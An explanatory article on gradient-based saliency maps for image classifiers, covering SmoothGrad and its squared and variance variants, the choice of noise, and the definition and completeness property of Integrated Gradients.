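# SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for explaining image classifiers, and the choice of reference image

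## Gradients as explanations, and their two faults

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are two methods, both developed by researchers at Google, for explaining why an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gave a picture its label. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described the first, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) described the second. Each method produces a saliency map, a heatmap that gives every pixel a number meant to express its importance to the prediction. An engineer might use one to check whether a classifier that correctly labels boats relies on the boats or on the water around them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist would want to know which lesions led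 to the grade.

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. A 224 by 224 image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its list has 150,528 entries. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number, called the class score, for each category. A network for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually returns 1,000 scores and predicts the class with the highest score.

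The gradient of a class score is the list of its slopes. For each of the 150,528 inputs it gives the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that input changed by a tiny amount while all the others stayed put. One backward pass through the network yields the whole list. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made some of the first saliency maps this way, and their reasoning was simple. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight would tell how much the pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

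$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the gradient $w$ in place of the weights. The resulting maps carried real information. The researchers used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got a 46.4% error rate, against 29.9% for the winner, though they had not trained their network on object locations.

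### Which score?

"Class score" can mean two things. The last layer of a classifier produces logits, raw numbers $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ of any size, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The two have different gradients. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

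which means that the gradient of a probability involves every other class as well, and that it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain.

Logits have a different weakness, because adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to every logit changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concluded that logit gradients can have any structure without any change in how the classifier behaves. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this by altering VGG19, a widely used network. Heatmaps of the logits were then badly distorted, while heatmaps of the probabilities were unchanged. The alteration was deliberate, but training does not rule out milder versions, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities.

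The two Google papers differ on this point. The Integrated Gradients paper defines its method for a function with values between 0 and 1, in other words a probability. Smilkov and his co-authors wrote of a "class activation function" and specified it only when comparing two classes in one picture, where they used logits. Many later papers don't state which they use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the measured performance of plain gradient methods varies considerably between logits and probabilities.

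### From gradient to heatmap

A gradient has three entries per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the forerunner of the Integrated Gradients paper, added up the three absolute values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article about Integrated Gradients, adds the signed values, then takes the absolute value of the sum. Captum, an open-source library from Meta, does the same by default.

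Suppose a pixel's entries are +3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue. The first rule gives 3, the second gives 6 and the third gives 0. The zero is correct for brightening all three channels equally, which would not change the score, but a shift towards red would still raise it.

Each entry in the gradient also has a sign. A positive entry means that raising the pixel value raises the score, and a negative entry means that raising it lowers the score. Some authors show the sign by colouring the map red and blue. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps hide evidence against a class. Smilkov and colleagues thought that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the usual test set are always white on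 black, so the sign has a consistent meaning. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. For ImageNet, they found absolute values clearer.

The last step is to cap the largest values, because a few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest. If the brightest colour goes to the largest value, the map can turn out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues lower every value above the 99th percentile to that level. Captum instead caps the top values that together hold 2% of the total attribution, which can be far fewer than 1% of the pixels when a few pixels dominate. In Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, the user chooses both the sign and the clipping percentages. The same values may therefore produce maps that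 look different.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a score is exactly a weighted sum of two pixels, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The gradient with respect to the first pixel is $w_1$, which is the score's sensitivity to that pixel, or how much $y$ changes per unit of change in $x_1$. The product $w_1x_1$ is the pixel's contribution, the part of $y$ that would disappear if $x_1$ fell to zero. People use the word "importance" for both sensitivity and contribution.

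Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investor whose capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar should go into the second, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want an explanation to show contribution, while sensitivity suits tasks such as finding the smallest change to an image that would fool the network.

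In a deep network the conflict goes further, because the slopes change with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, studied functions made of linear pieces, as many image networks are. They proved that no saliency map can in general both depend only on the linear piece that contains the image, as a sensitivity should, and account for the whole score, as contributions should. This is plausible because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights plus a constant, and a map has only $D$ numbers to represent them.

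Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ while both inputs are at most 1, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ once both exceed 1, and $f = 0$ elsewhere. At both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the slope is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. Suppose we move in a straight line from (0, 0) to each point and credit each input with the rise it causes along the way. Up to (1, 1), the first input gets 1 and the second gets 3. From there to (1.5, 1.5), they get another 1.5 and 0.5, for totals of 2.5 and 3.5, so the second input gets more credit. Continuing to (4, 4) gives totals of 10 and 6, so the first input gets more. Srinivas and Fleuret call the result at (1.5, 1.5) counter-intuitive because the score there is more sensitive to the first input, but this objection applies only if the credits are meant to measure sensitivity.

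### The first fault: noise

Raw gradient maps look noisy. Some bright pixels fall on the object, but many others are scattered across the picture with no visible pattern. To find the cause, Smilkov and colleagues examined how the gradient changes between nearly identical images. They added one small sample of random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to an image and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The original and the copy look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the derivative with respect to a single pixel changed sharply along the way, even when measured as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient at each step.

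Such jumps are unsurprising because these networks are usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope switches abruptly between 1 and 0. Training adjusts the weights to get the labels right, but it doesn't force the slopes at neighbouring images to agree. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that the gradients of plain networks look more and more like white noise as layers are added, though residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, are much less affected. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already warned that changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

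It is unclear whether the scattered pixels are noise. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that they might faithfully describe what the network does. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) used four sets of images to train networks that were identical except for how rounded the corner of the ReLU was. The gradients became consistently grainier as the corner approached its standard sharp form. They also argue mathematically that fine grain in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. If so, smoothing the map removes accurate information about the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the matter as uncertain.

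Part of the dispute may be about scale. The gradient describes exactly how the classifier's output responds to an infinitesimal change to the image. But if the slope reverses over a distance too small to see, the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of any change a person would notice.

### The second fault: saturation

A score can also level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the input even though it is responsible for the entire score.

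Real networks do this too. In their 2016 paper, the same three researchers took thirty random ImageNet images, dimmed each one to black, and tracked the score of the top class in GoogleNet, a 22-layer network, as they restored the brightness. The score flattened for every image, and for most images it did so by a fifth of normal brightness. The logits, which are the scores before softmax squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, flattened as well, so softmax alone doesn't explain the effect. A network that is good at recognising cameras seems to give the camera class a high score even when the picture is very dim, and further brightening raises that score only a little.

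Their best example is a photograph that GoogleNet labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was relying on the background, they blacked out those regions and ran the picture again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is a single image, and blacking out a region is a much larger change than the tiny one a gradient describes, but the result makes it hard to argue that the high-gradient pixels were the reason for the label.

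Heatmaps make saturation hard to spot because the display rescales every map to fill the available range of brightness. When the slopes on the camera are close to zero, the brightest pixels are only the largest of some very small numbers, but the map looks as strong as any other.

### Two remedies for two faults

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to address the first fault. SmoothGrad, as they define it, averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, so it still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. Sundararajan and his co-authors designed Integrated Gradients to address the second fault. It measures each pixel's contribution by dividing a score among the pixels relative to a reference image, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black picture in their own experiments).

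Neither method fixes the fault that the other addresses. In the one-input example at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 must shift the input by five standard deviations to reach any slope, so SmoothGrad's averaged gradient stays practically zero. Integrated Gradients with a reference value of 0 attributes the full rise of 1 to the input. But when Ancona and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and three related methods on Inception V3, a later relative of GoogleNet, they found that all four were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class, which left the heatmaps full of fine-grained noise.

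### Judging a map without an answer key

Comparing the two methods requires a standard of correctness, usually called faithfulness. A saliency map is faithful if it agrees with what the model used, whether or not a viewer finds it plausible. Faithfulness cannot be checked directly, because nobody knows what the model used, which is why the map is needed in the first place.

Looking at the maps does not solve this. Ancona and colleagues point out that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, so they penalise a method that correctly shows a network doing something strange. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a picture of ramen that a network labelled "soup bowl" with 50% probability. SmoothGrad highlights some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works on one of the network's inner layers, highlights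 the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions to recognise the dish.

Such disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since the methods make different assumptions about what importance means. This is at least partly right for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, because a map of sensitivities should differ from a map of contributions, as the two investments did. But each method can also fail at its own task, and it would be useful to know how often.

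One way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how the network's score changes. Sundararajan and his co-authors distrusted such tests in 2017, because an odd change in the score could mean that the map is wrong, that the network has learned something odd, or that the damaged picture is unlike the training images. They could think of no experiment that would distinguish these cases, so they argued for their method from axioms instead.

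## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image

Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative with respect to a single pixel fluctuates between images that look identical, so its value at any one of them is partly due to chance. SmoothGrad reduces this effect by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. It requires no retraining, and the same averaging works on other gradient-based maps, including those of Integrated Gradients.

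### The procedure

1. Pick a class, a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Copy the image and add an independent random number to each of its entries, drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the copy through the network and compute the gradient of the class score at that copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $n$ gradients, then average them entry by entry.

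As a formula,

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The result has the same shape as an ordinary gradient, so it becomes a heatmap in the same way.

Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by looking at maps from Inception v3. They state the noise level as a fraction of the range from the smallest to the largest pixel value. The maps lost most of their speckle and kept the structure of the picture at noise levels between 10% and 20%, though the best level varied by image. They saw little further change when averaging more than 50 copies. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they did not know why. They also found that training a network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

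Later papers have mostly used values close to these. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 10% noise and 50 copies, and *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used 15% and 50. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) searched a much wider range, with noise levels from 0.02 to 0.30 and between 20 and 300 copies.

### What the average estimates

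Define a new score $S_\sigma(x)$ as the average class score over all possible noisy copies of $x$. Now brighten one pixel of $x$ by a tiny amount. Every noisy copy brightens by the same amount at the same pixel, so the change in the average score equals the average of the changes:

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Signed SmoothGrad, the plain average, estimates the right-hand side. The equation still holds for ReLU networks, despite their sharp corners, because the score has no jumps and a random copy lands exactly on a corner with probability zero. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state the same result in terms of convolution: $S_\sigma$ is the original score blurred by a Gaussian. Signed SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a blurred score.

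This blurring mixes the scores of different images. It does not blur the photograph or the heatmap, so neighbouring pixels in the heatmap can still have very different values.

A single ReLU shows the effect. Let the score be $\max(0,x)$ and let $\sigma$ be 0.1. The raw slope is 0 at $x=-0.05$ and 1 at $x=0.05$. 31% of the noisy copies of $-0.05$ land above zero, so the averaged slope there is 0.31. At $x=0.05$ it is 0.69, and between the two points it rises gradually instead of jumping at zero.

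The result no longer holds if we take the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging, because the average is then in general not the gradient of any function. Take $S = x_1x_2$, whose gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. Near the point $(1,-1)$, with little noise, the average of the absolute values is practically $(|x_2|, |x_1|) = (-x_2, x_1)$. For any smooth function, the rate at which the first slope changes with $x_2$ must equal the rate at which the second slope changes with $x_1$. These rates are −1 and +1, so no smooth function has these slopes. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does less harm because it only hides the sign of a correct gradient.

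### How many copies

If a pixel's derivative varies between copies with standard deviation $s$, its average over $n$ copies has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$, which is $0.26s$ for 15 copies and $0.14s$ for 50. Halving the error again takes 200 copies, each with its own backward pass, which is why the maps seem to stop improving at around 50. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their maps for another network, VGG16, settled at 50 to 70 copies.

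Even when adding copies no longer visibly changes the map, individual pixels can still be wrong. With 50 copies, a pixel whose true average is well below $0.14s$ is indistinguishable from one whose average is zero. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a worst-case bound, to calculate how many copies a desired accuracy requires. By this bound, it takes 185 copies to be 95% sure that the error in one pixel's average is at most a tenth of its derivative's full range. For gradients, the possible range grows with the size of the network's weights, so no single number of copies suits every network.

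*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) averaged over 15 noisy copies and attributed that number to the original SmoothGrad paper, but that paper used 50 copies when it compared noise levels. The benchmark's signed maps therefore had almost twice the sampling error of maps averaged over 50 copies.

### Cancellation, and the squared variants

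Positive and negative gradient values can cancel when SmoothGrad averages them. Two variants avoid this. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each copy's gradient, entry by entry, before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) describes it as the variance analogue of SmoothGrad.

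Hooker and colleagues note that SmoothGrad-Squared is not in the 2017 paper but is the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. So anyone who ran that code with its default setting computed a different quantity from the one in the formula.

Consider two pixels. Pixel A's derivative is +1 or −1 with equal odds, depending on the copy, and pixel B's is always 0.2.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked first |
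|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SmoothGrad | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1 | 0.04 | A |
| VarGrad | 1 | 0 | A |

The three rows are related because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore equals VarGrad plus the square of signed SmoothGrad.

These values assume unlimited copies. With 15 copies, pixel A's signed average is rarely zero. Ranked by absolute value, A places above B about 30% of the time and ties with it another 31%. With 50 copies, A still places above B about 12% of the time.

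Which ranking is right depends on why A's derivative changes sign, and there are at least two possible reasons. The network might respond to contrast, so that the score rises when A becomes either brighter or darker than its neighbour. If the two pixels are equal in the original image, the score plotted against A's brightness forms a V there, with slopes of −1 and +1. Then A matters a great deal, but signed SmoothGrad misses it. Alternatively, the score might zigzag as A brightens, rising and falling by 0.001 with slopes of +1 and −1. Then A hardly matters, but SmoothGrad-Squared ranks it first. Both cases produce the same derivatives, so no average of derivatives can distinguish them. To tell them apart, one would have to change A by a visible amount and measure how the score changes.

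VarGrad has a more obvious gap, since it gives a score of zero to pixel B, the only pixel with a perfectly reliable effect. If the classifier is a weighted sum of the pixels, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so the variance is zero everywhere and VarGrad's map is blank, while signed SmoothGrad returns the exact weights.

Hooker and colleagues found that both variants far outperformed signed SmoothGrad in a removal test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels. The table suggests one reason the choice of average could matter so much.

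### Why the maps look cleaner

The 2017 paper presented its explanation as a conjecture and acknowledged that noise might simply affect different textures differently. Three groups have since tried to give a mathematical explanation.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average as a Taylor series. For one input, writing $M$ for the raw gradient, it is

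$$\hat M(x) \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

"Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative" (Seo et al., 2018) writes SmoothGrad as a series, finds no smoothing term in it, and concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. On this analysis, SmoothGrad is the raw gradient plus higher-order derivatives, which might be what improves the maps.

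This conclusion looks mistaken, because the series describes the smoothing. The second derivative of $M$ is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so the $\sigma^2$ term lowers peaks and raises troughs. For a gradient of the form $\sin(kx)$, the series sums to $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}\sin(kx)$. With 10% noise, a ripple that repeats once over the pixel range keeps 82% of its height, and one that repeats ten times practically vanishes.

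The series is also difficult to apply to real classifiers. In a ReLU network, the second and higher derivatives of the score are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they don't exist, so the formula, taken literally, would give back the raw gradient. Seo and his co-authors recognise that most networks are not smooth, and appeal to theorems that let a smooth function stand in for such a network. They also say that they could not test the idea because computing the terms is infeasible.

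Their result on VarGrad holds up better. They found that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the image. This is easy to confirm without the series, because adding any weighted sum of pixels to the score shifts every copy's gradient by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connected SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs around it. Their variant, C-LIME, scores many noisy copies and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores by least squares. With unlimited copies and the same Gaussian noise, the fitted weights equal the SmoothGrad map. The proof uses Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise:

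$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varepsilon,\, S(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

The right-hand side is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the slope of a regression line. Each entry of a SmoothGrad map is therefore the slope of the best straight line through the scores as the corresponding input value varies. I find this the most useful of the three accounts because it explains both the clean maps and the blind spot. The maps are clean because small wiggles in the score have little effect on the fitted line, and the blind spot arises because the best straight line through a V is flat.

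In practice, least squares takes far more computation than SmoothGrad. It needs more copies than inputs to have a unique answer, which means over 150,000 copies for the images in the previous section, while SmoothGrad gets a slope for every input from each backward pass. Agarwal and his co-authors checked the equivalence on small networks for tables of at most 15 features, but not on images, and found that the two explanations agreed at about 100 copies.

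The third account concerns stability. An attacker can sometimes change an image's saliency map completely without visibly altering the image or changing its label. Wang and colleagues proved that if the score never exceeds $F$ in size, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance between two images. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore divides this limit by four. When they attacked maps of CIFAR-10, Flower and ImageNet classifiers, SmoothGrad was more robust than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients by most of their measures.

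The limit is loose. For a probability, $F$ is 1, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the map can change by up to 200 per unit of distance. Stability is also useful only if the map is otherwise right, since a blank map never changes.

### Noise that leaves the pixel range

Gaussian noise pushes a black pixel below the valid range half the time. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, using 50 copies of each and 20% noise. Every image was affected, and 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. They call this the method's "inherent noise" because using more copies does not remove it.

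AdaptGrad keeps nearly all noisy pixel values within the valid range by giving each pixel its own noise level. The noise's standard deviation is the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the range, divided by about 2.24. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a standard deviation of 0.22, a pixel at 0.05 gets 0.02, and a fully black or white pixel gets no noise. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on each pixel's brightness.

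The evidence for AdaptGrad is mainly visual. Its maps show finer detail than SmoothGrad's, and on VGG16 they score higher on sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is (0.561 against 0.533). But the raw gradient also scores higher than SmoothGrad, at 0.542, so sparseness doesn't measure how well a method removes noise. The researchers say that such metrics evaluate explanations only indirectly. They also do not show that out-of-range values cause the remaining speckle. The added noise could also cause it by making the image unlike the training images, even when every pixel is within the valid range.

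In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that forecasts the weather. They found that noise in the input shifts the bright regions of its gradient map, so averaging the noisy maps pixel by pixel spreads one region over several places. Noise that changed the forecast by only about 1% visibly rearranged the map.

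They trace the movement to parts that image classifiers also have. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the largest value in a small window and sends the whole gradient back to that position, so a spike of noise can redirect the gradient to a neighbouring position. In transformers, noise can change which patches the network attends to. Their method, WassersteinGrad, computes a consensus of the displaced maps based on how far the importance would have to move between them.

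It is unclear how much this matters for photographs. Essafouri and his co-authors accept that plain averaging works well on images, and they ran their experiments on weather data. The smeared average is also still the correct gradient of the blurred score, even though it poorly represents a typical single map.

### Does averaging erase what the network does?

If the speckle in a raw gradient reflects how the score $S$ actually behaves, SmoothGrad removes accurate information. SmoothGrad explains the blurred score $S_\sigma$, so its map omits any behavior of $S$ that $S_\sigma$ lacks.

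The pixel that makes the score zigzag by 0.001 has a raw gradient five times that of pixel B, but brightening B across its whole range would raise the score by 0.2. Smoothing away the zigzag therefore loses nothing for someone who wants to know why the network recognised a gazelle. The zigzag might matter a lot to someone trying to fool the network, and the raw gradient is the better guide for that purpose, because 150,000 imperceptible changes, each in the right direction, can add up to a large change in the score.

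Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose experiments with rounded ReLUs appeared in the previous section, tried to measure the loss. They compute how fine-grained a map is on average, and call the difference between the raw gradient map and the processed one the "explanation gap". These are their results for SmoothGrad, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000:

| Network | Grain of raw gradient | Grain of SmoothGrad | Gap |
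|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same, with rounded ReLUs | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad removed about 27% of the speckle in the plain ReLU network, 6% in ResNet-50 and under 1% in the transformer. If the speckle is real information, losing it is a serious problem mainly for plain ReLU networks, which few people still use.

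I would not read the gap as a measure of faithfulness, though. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so treating the gap as faithfulness means assuming that the raw gradient is perfectly faithful, which is the point in dispute. The gap also depends only on the average grain of the two maps, not on where their bright pixels are, so two maps that highlight opposite corners of the picture could have a gap of zero.

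Evidence that doesn't come from the gradients themselves would be more convincing, and there is a little. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that SmoothGrad reliably located known features in brain scans, which suggests that averaging preserves information at the scale of regions, though not necessarily of single pixels.

A less-discussed weakness in the case for SmoothGrad is that theம method uses much more noise than the demonstration that motivates it. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the jumping derivative with invisible noise of standard deviation 0.01, but SmoothGrad adds visible noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. That is ten to twenty times as much if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and twenty to forty times as much if they run from −1 to 1. The demonstration therefore justifies averaging over invisible changes, but not over visible ones, which may alter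 the picture enough that the network's output should change. A sensible check would be to count how many noisy copies still get the original label.

### The choice of noise

SmoothGrad needs no reference image because it doesn't compare the image with another one. It averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the image whose size depends on the amount of noise added, and neither the network nor the photograph determines how large that neighbourhood should be. The choice of noise is therefore an assumption, which is consistent with Sarpong and Commey's view that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

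The word "neighbourhood" is slightly misleading, because none of the noisy copies are close to the original image. With $\sigma = 0.1$, practically every noisy copy of an image with 150,528 entries lies at a distance of about 39 from the original ($0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$). For comparison, a black image and a white one are 388 apart.

The noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the score rises with pixel C at a slope of 1 while C is within 0.05 of its current value, but is flat beyond that range. The score rises with pixel D at a slope of 0.5 everywhere.

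| Noise level | Signed SmoothGrad, C | Signed SmoothGrad, D | SmoothGrad-Squared, C | SmoothGrad-Squared, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the signed average, C ranks first at 2% noise and D ranks first at 10%. With SmoothGrad-Squared, the order changes between 10% and 20%, within the range the 2017 paper recommends. Every number in the table is a correct average of slopes over its own neighbourhood.

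Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat such reversals as a general property of SmoothGrad-Squared, and show maps of ResNet-50 that differ visibly as the noise changes. They explain this using signal processing. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid changes in the score, because a fast ripple has steep slopes, while averaging over noisy copies damps them. Together the two steps let through a band of frequencies set by $\sigma$. This can be checked for the signed average, where a ripple of fixed height in the score contributes most when its wavelength is $2\pi\sigma$, which is about 0.6 times the pixel range at 10% noise and 1.3 times at 20%.

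Their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared includes similar damping, which is hard to reconcile with the definition, because squared gradients cannot cancel when averaged. A ripple $a\sin(kx)$ in the score adds about $a^2k^2/2$ to the averaged square however wide the noise becomes, just as pixel A kept its value of 1. The reversals are real, as pixels C and D show, but the tuner doesn't seem to cause them in the squared version.

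The same three researchers propose two ways to handle the choice of noise level. The first is to choose the $\sigma$ at which the band best matches the classifier's frequencies. This calculation uses the doubtful formula, so the resulting value is doubtful too. The second, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over many noise levels. This makes the result less dependent on any one level, but someone still has to choose the weight of each. The researchers weighted all levels from 0 to 1 equally, which they say they did for simplicity.

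The choice of noise distribution is equally open. Wang and colleagues also tried uniform noise, where every value within a fixed radius is equally likely, and it too made the maps more stable. A bigger change would be to correlate the noise between pixels. SmoothGrad's noise is independent at each pixel, whereas real changes of lighting brighten whole regions at once. The equivalence that Agarwal and colleagues proved also holds for correlated noise, so a version that brightened and darkened neighbouring pixels together would have the same theoretical support, though it would generally produce a different map.

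A figure such as "15% noise" is ambiguous without the range of pixel values it refers to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses the range from the smallest to the largest value in the image itself, so a photograph taken in fog gets less noise than one taken in sunshine. Zhou and colleagues use the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset, so both photographs get the same amount.

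## Integrated Gradients: dividing a score among pixels relative to a reference image

SmoothGrad averages slopes around an image. Integrated Gradients instead follows the class score from a reference image to the image itself and divides the total change among the pixels. For an image $x$ and a reference image $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of input $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

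where $F$ is the class score.

### The formula, factor by factor

The expression $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ is a blend of the reference image and the photograph, equal to the reference image at $\alpha=0$ and the photograph at $\alpha=1$. With a black reference image, the blend at $\alpha=0.3$ is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the slope of the score with respect to input $i$, averaged over all the blends. The factor $(x_i-x_i')$ is the change in input $i$ from the reference image to the photograph.

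Integrated Gradients multiplies a slope, in score per unit of pixel value, by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value. The result is an amount of score, so it is a contribution, whereas the gradient and SmoothGrad give sensitivities. For the investor in the first section, with zero as the reference, the formula gives the same two contributions listed there. A pixel with the same value in the image and the reference always gets zero, however the network uses it.

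Attributions can be negative. In a retinal photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of the lesions and negative ones inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

Most of the score to be divided can come from a short stretch of the path. In the GoogleNet tests from the first section, nearly all of the rise in the score usually came in the first fifth of the path. Individual pixels can still gain or lose credit where the score is nearly flat, as long as the gains and losses roughly cancel.

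### Completeness

The attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the reference image. To prove it, write $g(\alpha) = F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ for the score along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$$

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $F(x)-F(x')$.

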